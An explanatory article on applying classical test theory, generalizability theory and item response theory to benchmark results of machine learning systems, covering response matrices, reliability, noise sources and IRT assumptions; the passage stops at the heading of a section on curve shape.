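# Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory for Measuring the Abilities of Machine Learning Systems

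## What are the two theories, and who are the examinees?

Classical test theory (CTT) and item response theory (IRT) are the two main statistical theories of mental testing. Both use a person's test answers to calculate a number that describes the person. CTT goes back to work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. It analyzes total scores and treats part of every total as error. IRT was developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It models each question separately, giving the probability that a person of a certain ability answers it correctly. IRT is used for exams such as the Graduate Record Examinations and for the PISA surveys of school pupils.

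Machine learning researchers test their systems on sets of questions called benchmarks and usually report the percentage answered correctly. Since about 2016, some researchers have also fitted IRT models to the same answers, hoping to learn which questions are hard and which ones separate strong systems from weak ones. But both theories were developed for human test takers, and machines are unusual examinees. A machine can take the same test a thousand times without tiring, and a small change in its instructions can alter its score.

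### From a table of answers to an accuracy score

Suppose that four systems each attempt five questions, or items, and that a script marks every answer 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.60 |
| System C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
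| System D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |

In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) call such a table a response matrix and describe it as the end product of every AI evaluation, however complex. Adding up a row gives the sum score, and dividing that by the number of items gives accuracy. The main figure on an ordinary leaderboard is therefore a classical test score.

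Systems B and C tie at 0.60. B solved the easier items and missed the harder ones. C missed item 2, which every other system solved, but was the only system to solve item 5. C may have an unusual strength, or it may have made one lucky guess. The sum score treats B and C the same, but an IRT model that lets some items count for more than others can give them different ability estimates.

Real matrices are larger and less tidy. In Truong and Koyejo's collection, the matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, where systems repair reported faults in real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Some cells hold fractions, such as those for CRUXEval, a benchmark on predicting what a piece of code does, which give the share of ten attempts that succeeded. Other cells are empty because nobody ran that system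 on that item.

### What counts as one examinee

With people, the rows of the matrix need no explanation. With machines they do. The examinee here is one fixed configuration, made up of:

- the weights, meaning the numbers that the system learned in training;
- the prompt template, the standing text wrapped around each item;
- the decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word;
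- the tools, together with any software that runs them.

Changing any of these may change answers in the row, so the new configuration should have its own row.

The effect can be large. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, note that the language model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. The weights were the same, but the evaluators had used different harnesses, the programs that turn items into prompts and mark the output. The service that hosts the weights can also affect scores. When Batzner and colleagues reran three systems on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM suite, they found blank answers and zero scores on a reasoning task in the official records for one of them, Pythia. Their own copy of Pythia produced text and scored a few points.

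An agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, and its performance can depend as much on the software around the language model as on the model's weights. This software, called a scaffold, runs the tools, passes results back and helps the system recover from errors. Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 system-administration tasks, has 128 rows in Truong and Koyejo's data, each pairing one of 42 language models with one of 31 scaffolds. According to the textbook, what a row should represent depends on what one wants to measure. Someone interested in the language model alone would have to average over scaffolds somehow, while someone interested in the working system can treat each pairing as its own examinee.

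The second course is the safer default, because a scaffold's effect can differ between models, so one can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Switching from one scaffold to the other raised one model's accuracy substantially and lowered the other's.

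However, two runs of the same examinee can also differ. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the HELM reruns matched the official scores on roughly 92% of items, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random sampling. Even at a fixed temperature, a system can answer the same item differently from one run to the next. CTT treats this variation within one examinee as measurement error.

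### The classical equation

CTT writes an examinee's observed sum score as X = T + E, where T is the true score, the expected value of X over repetitions of the same measurement, and E is an error that averages to zero. If system A has a true score of 3.6 on the five items above, its observed 4 contains an error of +0.4, and a second run that yields 3 contains an error of −0.6. We observe only X, not T or E. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, credit the theory to Spearman, to Melvin Novick's 1966 paper, which set out its axioms, and to Frederic Lord and Novick's 1968 book, which is still the standard statement. Reliability, which is defined from this equation, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. The equation describes the test as a whole, and items enter it only as terms in the sum score.

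### The item response curve

IRT gives each item a curve. The horizontal axis is ability, written θ, and the height of the curve is the probability P of a correct answer:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b sets where on the ability axis the curve rises, and the discrimination a sets how steeply. When θ equals b, the expression inside σ is zero, so P is 0.5 whatever a is.

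A system with θ = 1 answers an item with b = 0 correctly with probability P = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 if a = 1, and P = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if a = 2. For a weaker system with θ = −1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.12. The stronger system's chance of success is therefore 46 percentage points higher than the weaker system's on the item with a = 1, and 76 points higher on the item with a = 2. A correct answer to the item with a = 2 is thus better evidence that the system is the stronger one.

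Multiple choice spoils this picture at the lower end, because a system that knows nothing still picks the right option out of four about a quarter of the time. A floor c handles that. A ceiling d does the same job at the top, where even a very strong system may miss an item, for instance because the answer key is wrong. With both in place the formula becomes

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

and b now marks the ability at which P lies halfway between floor and ceiling. The usual names count the item parameters in use. The table works each version out for an item with b = 0, taking a = 2, c = 0.25 and d = 0.95 wherever the parameter applies.

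| IRT model | Formula for P | θ = −3 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL (Rasch) | σ(θ − b) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2PL | σ(a(θ − b)) | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3PL | c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4PL | c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the first of these in 1960. Allan Birnbaum's 2PL and 3PL appeared in 1968 in Lord and Novick's book, which also codified CTT and is a standard text for both theories. Barton and Lord proposed the ceiling in 1981.

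Analysts have to estimate abilities and item parameters together from the response matrix. Birnbaum's procedure starts with rough ability estimates, such as sum scores, and finds the item parameters that best fit them. It then holds those item parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats. Adding the same amount to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale is a convention. Analysts commonly set the average ability in the calibrating group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A θ of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average, whether the group consisted of people or machine learning systems.

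### How IRT reached machine learning

The first applications treated classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, as the test takers. A preliminary study used only random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found that ability rose with the number of trees. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues tested 128 classifiers from 15 families. They treated each case in a dataset as an item and fitted a 3PL curve to it. They also added seven artificial examinees whose behaviour they knew in advance, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed at random. Estimated ability tracked accuracy, but not linearly.

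Their examinees fit the definition above only loosely. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a classifier ten times, each time on a different nine-tenths of the data, and tests each trained copy on the remaining tenth. Each row of their matrix therefore combines the answers of ten trained copies, so it describes a learning method and its settings rather than a single set of weights.

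In the same year, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) introduced the method to language processing, using people's answers to calibrate the items. Each of the 180 items was a pair of sentences, and the task was to judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. About 1,000 crowd workers labelled each half of the set, and attention checks left 976 for one half and 983 for the other. The researchers fitted IRT models to the workers' answers and discarded items that fitted badly or barely separated strong workers from weak ones. They used the remaining items as a scale to measure software relative to the human crowd. They found that a system with high accuracy did not always get a high ability score, because the score also depended on which items it got right.

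As in these two studies, some researchers still calibrate items on machines and others on humans, and a θ of 1 means something different in each case. Three years later Lalor's group replaced its human crowd with ensembles of trained systems, which made answers much cheaper to collect.

Meanwhile, other studies broadened what counted as an item. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, treated whole video games as items and game-playing agents as examinees. They left out the guessing floor, reasoning that an agent pressing buttons at random should score poorly. Pereira et al. (2025), in *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity*, returned to classifiers as examinees but treated each dataset as an item. They used the results to assemble two benchmarks of 30 datasets each, one chosen for variety and the other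 for difficulty.

Language models have made the datasets larger. Truong and Koyejo use data on 4,416 systems and 21,176 items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Fitting methods built for school exams are hard to use at this scale. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) describe the conventional methods as computationally demanding and numerically unstable, and recast the fitting as a series of smaller matrix problems.

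Other recent work changes what the cells contain. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) deals with continuous scores, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right-or-wrong marks with probabilities. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) studies the benchmarks themselves, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) studies benchmarks that exist in several languages. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a variant of IRT that maps how particular systems interact with particular items.

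In a small example of IRT's everyday use, Batzner and colleagues fitted a model with a single ability to answers from three unrelated benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Wordle Arena (a word game). The Wordle items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty. The researchers took this as a sign that GPQA might soon stop separating the best systems, while Wordle Arena would continue to.

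### Whether anyone publishes the answers

All of this work requires the individual cells of the response matrix. A leaderboard that printed only the four accuracies from the first table would omit the twenty cells needed to estimate difficulty or discrimination, and no one could recover them from the accuracies. Even a simple classical item statistic, such as the share of systems that solved item 5, requires those cells.

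*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run generates item-level answers, which evaluators routinely discard once they have the total. The paper comes with an archive, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 systems. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 systems. Batzner and colleagues say current reporting rarely includes item-level data. They run a larger repository, with results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, but the item-level files in it are optional attachments to the aggregate scores.

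Truong and Koyejo list 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full item-level matrices. That is a respectable number, but many matrices in the areas of greatest current interest have few rows. The matrix for WebArena, a test of web navigation, has 14 rows, and the one for AndroidWorld, a test of operating a phone, has 3. Gaps inside the matrices are also seldom accidental. In LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, older systems were tested on only the 713 or 880 problems that existed at the time, while newer ones were tested on all 1,055.

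One reason to withhold answers is that published items can leak into training data, after which a correct answer may show only that the system has seen the question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests held-out items, verified access or release after an embargo, and argues that openness also helps outsiders check for leaks. Another reason is the extra work, but the paper replies that the answers already exist, so the work lies in converting and checking files. That seems right for a single laboratory, though pooling files from many laboratories takes more work, as the paper concedes.

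Missing settings may be the harder problem to fix. Across the 31 reporting formats in Batzner and colleagues' repository, an average of only 23% of records include the temperature. The platform that ran the system is unknown or left out in 98% of all rows. An analyst can still fit an IRT model to such data, but two rows with the same name may belong to different examinees.

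## What does a classical test score assume about a machine?

If an evaluation record omits the temperature or the prompt, it is also impossible to tell what would count as repeating the measurement, and classical test theory defines the true score as an average over such repetitions. Psychologists have to imagine the repetitions when they test people. Researchers can often carry them out on a machine, but they must decide what to change from one repetition to the next.

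### Repeating a test on an examinee without a memory

The classical notion of error comes from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a star's position on many nights can treat the measurements as independent and take their average as an estimate of the true position. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) points out that this reasoning fails for mental tests. People learn from a test, tire of it and get used to the procedure, so the second score depends on the first.

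Lord and Novick got around the problem in their 1968 book by borrowing a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Suppose we repeatedly ask a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, and make him forget each time that we asked. He is unsure of his view, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the share of yes answers approaches the probability that he says yes, and that probability is his true score on the question.

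A language model comes close to meeting the conditions Lazarsfeld imagined for Mr. Brown, because answering a question leaves its weights unchanged and a new conversation carries nothing over from the last. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, ran a study very similar to Lazarsfeld's thought experiment. The 25 language models rated 300 statements about their own behaviour, such as how readily they refuse requests. Each model rated each statement 30 times at temperature 1.0, each time in a new conversation, and its score on the statement was the mean of those ratings.

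Seven of the systems also exposed the probability of each possible answer. For these, Contreras could calculate the expected rating directly, and it agreed almost perfectly with the mean over repeated runs (average correlation 0.999). For such systems, an evaluator can compute the true score on a single item, which was never possible for a human examinee.

Repetitions must be independent of one another, which is what the brainwashing is meant to ensure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, found that the gateway handling the requests was storing replies and reusing them. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were byte-for-byte copies, so run-to-run noise appeared to be zero. Other setups can instead add variation between runs. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, each repetition starts from a different state unless someone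 deletes the notes. If a provider updates a hosted system halfway through, the repetitions no longer come from a single examinee.

### What changes from one repetition to the next

Even with perfect resets, a system has several true scores, depending on what the evaluator varies.

| What changes between repetitions | True score | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with fully deterministic output | The observed score | Nothing |
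| The random seed | Average accuracy on these items with this prompt | Chance in the choice of words |
| The seed and the wording of the prompt | Average accuracy on these items over all acceptable prompts | Chance and wording |
| The seed and the items | Average accuracy on all similar items with this prompt | Chance and the choice of items |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. It illustrates the distinction with 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy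 but not in generalized accuracy. The two estimates for a system can be nearly the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population.

Whether to vary the prompt depends on what counts as the examinee. If the prompt template is part of the examinee, as in the definition of a fixed configuration, then a new template makes a new examinee with its own true score. But to describe the language model in general, one has to treat the template as a source of error, possibly a large one. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites differences of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompt formats that varied only in details such as spacing, punctuation or the order of the examples. Lin adapts two classical terms to this situation, using test–retest reliability for the stability of scores when the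 same test is given again and parallel-forms reliability for the consistency of scores across prompts that mean the same thing.

Setting a system's temperature to zero removes noise, but it also changes the true score. At temperature 0 the system always picks the most probable next word, a method known as greedy decoding. Suppose a multiple-choice item requires a single letter and the right letter has a probability of 0.51. At temperature 1 the system's true score on that item is 0.51, but at temperature 0 it is 1, because the system always picks the right letter.

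Trained classifiers usually return the same label every time, so their run-to-run error is zero too. An evaluator interested in the learning method rather than one trained copy could retrain the classifier on new data for each repetition, but would then be estimating another true score.

### Noise from runs and noise from items

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "prediction noise" for the variation between runs on the same items and "data noise" for the variation that comes from drawing one set of items rather than another. Suppose that a system answers 80% of 500 items correctly and that the items are a random sample from a large pool. The standard error of the accuracy is

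√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. This is true even of a system with no run-to-run noise at all. It would score exactly 80% on these 500 items every time, but another 500 from the same pool would give a somewhat different figure.

For a single run, the formula already includes both kinds of noise. Separating them requires knowing how consistent the system is on each item. If it always solves 300 of the items and solves each of the other 200 half the time, its expected accuracy is still 80%. The prediction noise is then 1.4 points and the data noise 1.1 points, which combine to 1.8 because variances add (1.4² + 1.1² ≈ 1.8²). Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction noise to about 0.4 points but does not change the data noise, so the total falls only to about 1.2 points. Reducing the total much further would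 take more items.

Real tasks with the same average can differ in this respect. NIST's summary gives the example of two tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On a set of word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. On a logic task, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions. Rerunning the test would therefore help more with the logic task.

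Prediction noise can remain even under deterministic decoding, which should eliminate it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. A supposedly deterministic evaluation is therefore worth running at least twice.

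*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of the stability of reasoning systems, attributes only 0.6% of the variance in its comparison of language models to repeat effects, and 1.2% in its comparison of reasoning strategies. A repeat effect is a shift shared by a whole run, and chance successes and failures on separate items largely cancel out within a run. Chance in individual answers would instead be part of the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total in both comparisons. The result suggests that total scores are fairly stable between runs, but it doesn't show that individual answers are.

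Some leaderboards calculate their error bars from reruns alone. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard does this for its 89 command-line tasks, and its intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of language models that are adjacent in the ranking. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials, adding the error from sampling tasks and from the choice of harness, and found that the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The leaderboard's intervals are reasonable for a claim about those tasks under that harness, but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general, which is probably what most readers want to know about.

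Comparisons between two systems are less noisy when both answer the same items. An unusually hard sample then lowers both scores, so much of the data noise cancels in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that these paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller, especially where prediction noise exceeds data noise.

### Reliability and how to estimate it

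A standard error describes the precision of a score. Reliability compares the error with the differences between examinees:

ρ = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

A reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of the variance in observed scores reflects differences in true scores. Turning the formula around gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the typical size of the error in one examinee's score:

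SEM = SD(X) × √(1 − ρ)

True scores are unobservable, so analysts have to estimate reliability from the data. The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha. For a test of J items with item scores X₁ to X_J and sum score X,

α = J / (J − 1) × (1 − ΣVar(Xⱼ) / Var(X))

Alpha measures how strongly item scores vary together across examinees. When systems that do well on one item tend to do well on others, the variance of the sum scores is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. Suppose the sum scores on a 500-item benchmark have a standard deviation of 75 items, or 15 percentage points, so their variance is 5,625. If the item variances average 0.2, they add up to 100, and alpha is 500/499 × (1 − 100/5,625) = 0.98. Alpha easily reaches such values when a long benchmark is given to a varied group of systems.

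Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, stress that alpha is a lower bound. If the errors on different items are uncorrelated, alpha can't exceed the reliability, but it may be far below it. The scores of systems A to D in the previous section's small response matrix have an alpha of −0.94. If the four systems are deterministic and those five items are all we care about, their scores contain no error and the reliability is 1. But if the items are a sample from a larger pool, the negative alpha is a warning that a new sample might well reorder the systems. Item 5, which only system C solved, ranks them in the opposite order to item 2, which only C missed.

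Alpha also underestimates reliability when some items separate the systems much better than others. The chapter *Reliability* in Truong and Koyejo's textbook describes this as normal for AI benchmarks, where a few items distinguish the strongest systems and most no longer do. It recommends McDonald's omega, a similar coefficient that allows items to differ in how strongly they relate to a common factor.

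The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.60 raises its reliability to 0.75. The formula's standard derivation assumes that the new items are parallel to the old ones, meaning that they have the same true scores and error variance. Few real items satisfy this, though Sijtsma and colleagues note that the formula works reasonably well under some other conditions. Adding items that every system solves would lengthen a benchmark without making it more reliable.

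### The same benchmark in two groups of systems

Reliability depends on how much the examinees differ, so it is a property of a test and a group together. Suppose a benchmark is given to a mix of old and new, small and large systems, their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the reliability is 0.97. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is then 15 × √(1 − 0.97) = 2.6 points.

The same benchmark would be less reliable for a group of closely matched systems whose scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points. If the error is still 2.6 points, the error variance is 6.75 and the total variance is 9, so the reliability is 1 − 6.75/9 = 0.25. The items are the same and each score is as precise as before, but three quarters of the variance in scores is now error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability from 0.25 to 0.80 would require twelve times as many items.

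Buyers and researchers often choose among a few strong systems, while benchmark designers may report a reliability for a much wider range. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is more useful for such choices. With an SEM of 2.6 points and independent errors, two systems need to differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 2.6 = 7.2 points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. Few pairs of close rivals would differ by that much. The SEM can also change from one group of systems to another, because precision can vary with ability.

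### Splitting the error into its sources

The classical equation combines every kind of error in a single term, E, which makes it hard to decide whether to add items, runs or prompts. Lee Cronbach, after whom alpha is named, and three co-authors addressed this in a 1972 book on generalizability theory. Their approach treats each condition that could have been different, such as the item, prompt or rater, as a facet of the measurement and estimates how much variance each facet contributes.

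For systems that answer items marked by judges, the main components are:

- differences between systems, which are what the evaluator wants to measure;
- differences between items and between judges, such as hard questions and lenient judges, which shift every system's score alike;
- interactions between systems and items, which occur when a system is unusually good at particular questions;
- interactions between systems and judges, which occur when a judge favours particular systems;
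- the remaining interactions and random noise.

If the aim is to rank systems, hard items and lenient judges do no harm, because every system faces the same ones. Only the components that affect systems differently count as error. The generalizability coefficient, the counterpart of reliability, is then

G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ᵣ/(nᵢnⱼ))

where s stands for systems, i for items, j for judges and r for the remainder, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of items and judges. Take variances of 1 for systems, 3 for the system–item interaction, 0.5 for the system–judge interaction and 6 for the remainder. With 30 items and one judge, G is 0.56. Ten times as many items raise it to only 0.65, while keeping the 30 items and using three judges raises it to 0.75. The judge term has no nᵢ in it, so extra items can't shrink it.

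Psychometricians call the first step, estimating the components, a G-study, and the second, predicting G for other designs, a D-study. In a G-study, researchers need more than one answer per cell to distinguish a system's particular strength on an item from a lucky guess, as the chapter *Reliability* explains.

### What happens when judges score the answers

Anand's study applies this method to benchmarks whose open-ended answers need a judge. It covers 42 systems, made by combining 14 language models with 3 prompt configurations. Nine language models judged the answers, scoring each one three times from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set that Anand had screened for items that separate systems well.

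Differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2% on Arena-Hard. With one judge, adding items could not raise the coefficient for MT-Bench above 0.60, and reaching 0.80 with 30 items would have taken 25 judges. These results were partly due to the panel, which included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges on the panel, the one-judge limit rose to 0.798, and five judges were enough to reach 0.80 with 30 items. A published coefficient therefore depends on the judges as well as on the group of systems.

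The choice of group mattered in these real data, as it did in the worked example above. When Anand kept only the ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to systems dropped to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four item sets.

Anand's main experiment used one generic scoring guide for every benchmark. Replacing it with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, on matched material, raised the share due to systems from 4.8% to 8.4% and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Having judges pick the better of two answers improved results further, with a single-judge ceiling of 0.986, although this test had only 11 systems in its final analysis. But it also introduced a bias, since systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. If an evaluation always shows the same system first, that advantage recurs in every repetition, so it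 becomes part of the true score and can't be detected with a reliability coefficient.

Anand also compared the size of the error with published improvements. With one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 items, two systems had to differ by 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale for the gap to be detectable. All 17 of the published MT-Bench improvements in the comparison were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points. This suggests that many of them were too small for MT-Bench to detect, though it doesn't prove that any particular improvement was illusory, because the original papers used other judges and instructions.

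### What happens when an answer key does the marking

Messing applied generalizability theory to MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. The design crossed 200 questions with four prompt wordings, three language models and three temperatures, and repeated each combination eight times. Messing wanted to know how uncertain the average score was rather than how well the test ranked systems. Differences in item difficulty count as error here, because the average would fall if another 200 questions were harder.

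Items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, the interaction between items and systems for 10.5%, differences between systems for 6.7%, and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. In a simulated comparison on the same data, using a fixed budget for three repeats of each question gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using it for more questions and then for more wordings.

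The small prompt effect depended on which prompts counted as acceptable. Messing had also tried a fifth wording that lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving one. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Messing excluded the wording because it no longer requested the same kind of answer. That seems right, but the case shows how one careless prompt can dominate an evaluation.

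Other research finds a much larger role for prompts. According to Messing, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that rewording items while preserving their meaning explains nearly half of the variance in performance. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *Brittlebench* treats the reworded versions as nested within each item. Its prompt component therefore includes cases where a rewording helps on one question and hurts on another. Most of those effects cancel in an average over 200 questions, so prompt wording can change single answers a lot while having little effect on the total score.

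Messing found a different pattern in the safety benchmark AILuminate, where judges decide whether a reply is acceptable. With 141 items and three judges, the choice of judge and its interactions accounted for 73% of the variance of the average, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. An evaluator who followed the MMLU advice here and only bought more items would be spending money on the wrong thing. Messing suggests a small pilot study for each new evaluation because these shares vary so much.

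The method also works when language models are the raters. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Most of the error was common to the models, so averaging over more of them would not remove it.

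### A total score need not measure one thing

Benchmarks often mix very different questions, as MMLU does by covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Sijtsma and colleagues argue that CTT does not assume that all items reflect a single ability. Each item may have its own true score and measure a different attribute. They are replying to critics of sum scores, who sometimes argue that adding up such different items makes sense only if they all reflect one ability.

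Sijtsma and colleagues' version of the theory assumes very little. It splits every item score into a true part and an error part, and requires the errors to be uncorrelated with the true parts. If errors on different items are also uncorrelated, alpha is a lower bound on reliability. The theory doesn't require the repeated testing of Mr. Brown, because the true score need not be an expected value. Sijtsma and colleagues give the example of an absurd test that adds up a person's blood pressure, driving speed, arithmetic score and anxiety score. The theorems still apply to this sum, even though it may be useless.

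A system's accuracy on a mixed benchmark therefore has a true score and a reliability, like any other score. But the true score depends on the benchmark's particular mix of questions. Doubling the number of law questions would change it, and might change the ranking, even if the systems stayed the same.

Because classical test theory assumes so little, a high reliability reveals little about what a test measures. Contreras's questionnaire produced five scales with alphas of at least 0.93 across the 25 systems. But when 151 people rated samples of the systems' actual behaviour on the same five traits, the average correlation between those ratings and the systems' descriptions of themselves was only 0.09.

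## What does item response theory assume about a machine?

Classical test theory gives a true score to any mix of items, even an absurd one, because it offers no explanation of why examinees answer as they do. IRT offers one: each examinee has an ability, and that ability determines its chance of success on every item. The usual version, as Chen and colleagues describe it, makes four assumptions:

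- each examinee has a single ability;
- answers to different items are independent once that ability is known;
- the chance of a correct answer never falls as ability rises;
- the chance follows a particular curve, such as the 2PL.

### One ability

If every item's curve rises with θ, a system with a higher θ has a better chance on every item than a system with a lower one. Suppose a benchmark has 50 translations and 50 long multiplications. A translation program solves 45 of the translations and 5 of the multiplications, and a small language model with a calculator solves 5 of the translations and 45 of the multiplications. Both have a sum score of 50. A Rasch model therefore gives them the same θ and the same chance on each item, which is wrong for all 100 items.

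*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 language models on writing, checking and completing formal proofs. The paper notes that o4-mini had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, slightly ahead of o3. On the proof tasks, o4-mini was consistently in the bottom half of the group, and it scored 6% on one of them, compared with 22% for o3. A single ability could still explain these results, because two systems of different ability will score almost the same on items that are easy for both, as the AIME items were. Clear evidence against a single ability would require each system to lead by a wide margin on a different set of items.

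Analysts can also give each system several abilities. With two, the 2PL becomes P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b). Suppose θ₁ is reading, θ₂ is arithmetic, and a word problem has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 1. A system with abilities (2, 0) and a system with abilities (0, 2) then both have a 0.73 chance of solving it. The model assumes that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other, which is doubtful if the problem requires both.

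### Independent answers

Local independence means that, for examinees of the same ability, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. An examinee of ability θ therefore solves both items with probability P₁(θ) × P₂(θ). Test items usually correlate across a group, and Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, explains that these correlations come from differences in ability. Suppose half the systems have a 0.88 chance of solving each of two items and the other half have a 0.12 chance. Within each half, the answers to the two items are unrelated. Across the whole group, they have a correlation of 0.58, because a system that solves the first item probably belongs to the stronger half.

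Machines can violate the assumption in several ways. If ten questions concern one long document and the harness truncates it, a system may miss all ten for the same reason. An agent that breaks its working directory during one task may fail the next three. In the extreme case, a benchmark contains ten copies of a question and a system answers each copy identically. An IRT model counts these as ten pieces of evidence when there is only one, so the standard error it computes from those answers is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

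IRT models also treat the examinees as independent of one another. Two slightly different fine-tuned copies of the same language model are likely to share many mistakes, so they give less information about the items than two unrelated systems would.

### A chance that never falls

Suppose the answer key for a multiple-choice item lists B, but the right answer is C. Strong systems choose C and lose the mark, while systems that guess still choose B about a quarter of the time, so the chance of earning the mark falls as ability rises. The same could happen with a correct key, for instance on a question about a popular misconception, if systems trained on more text repeat the misconception more reliably.

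Negative correlations between items are a simple warning sign because, as Sijtsma and colleagues point out, models with one ability and rising curves do not allow them. In the small response matrix of systems A to D, items 2 and 5 have a correlation of −1, though with four systems that could easily be chance.

Fitting software can hide the problem. The 2PL in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* restricts the discrimination a to positive values, as many implementations do. Under that restriction, an item with the wrong answer key can't get a falling curve, so the software fits a nearly flat one. The item then looks uninformative when it actually lowers the best systems' scores.

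### A particular curve

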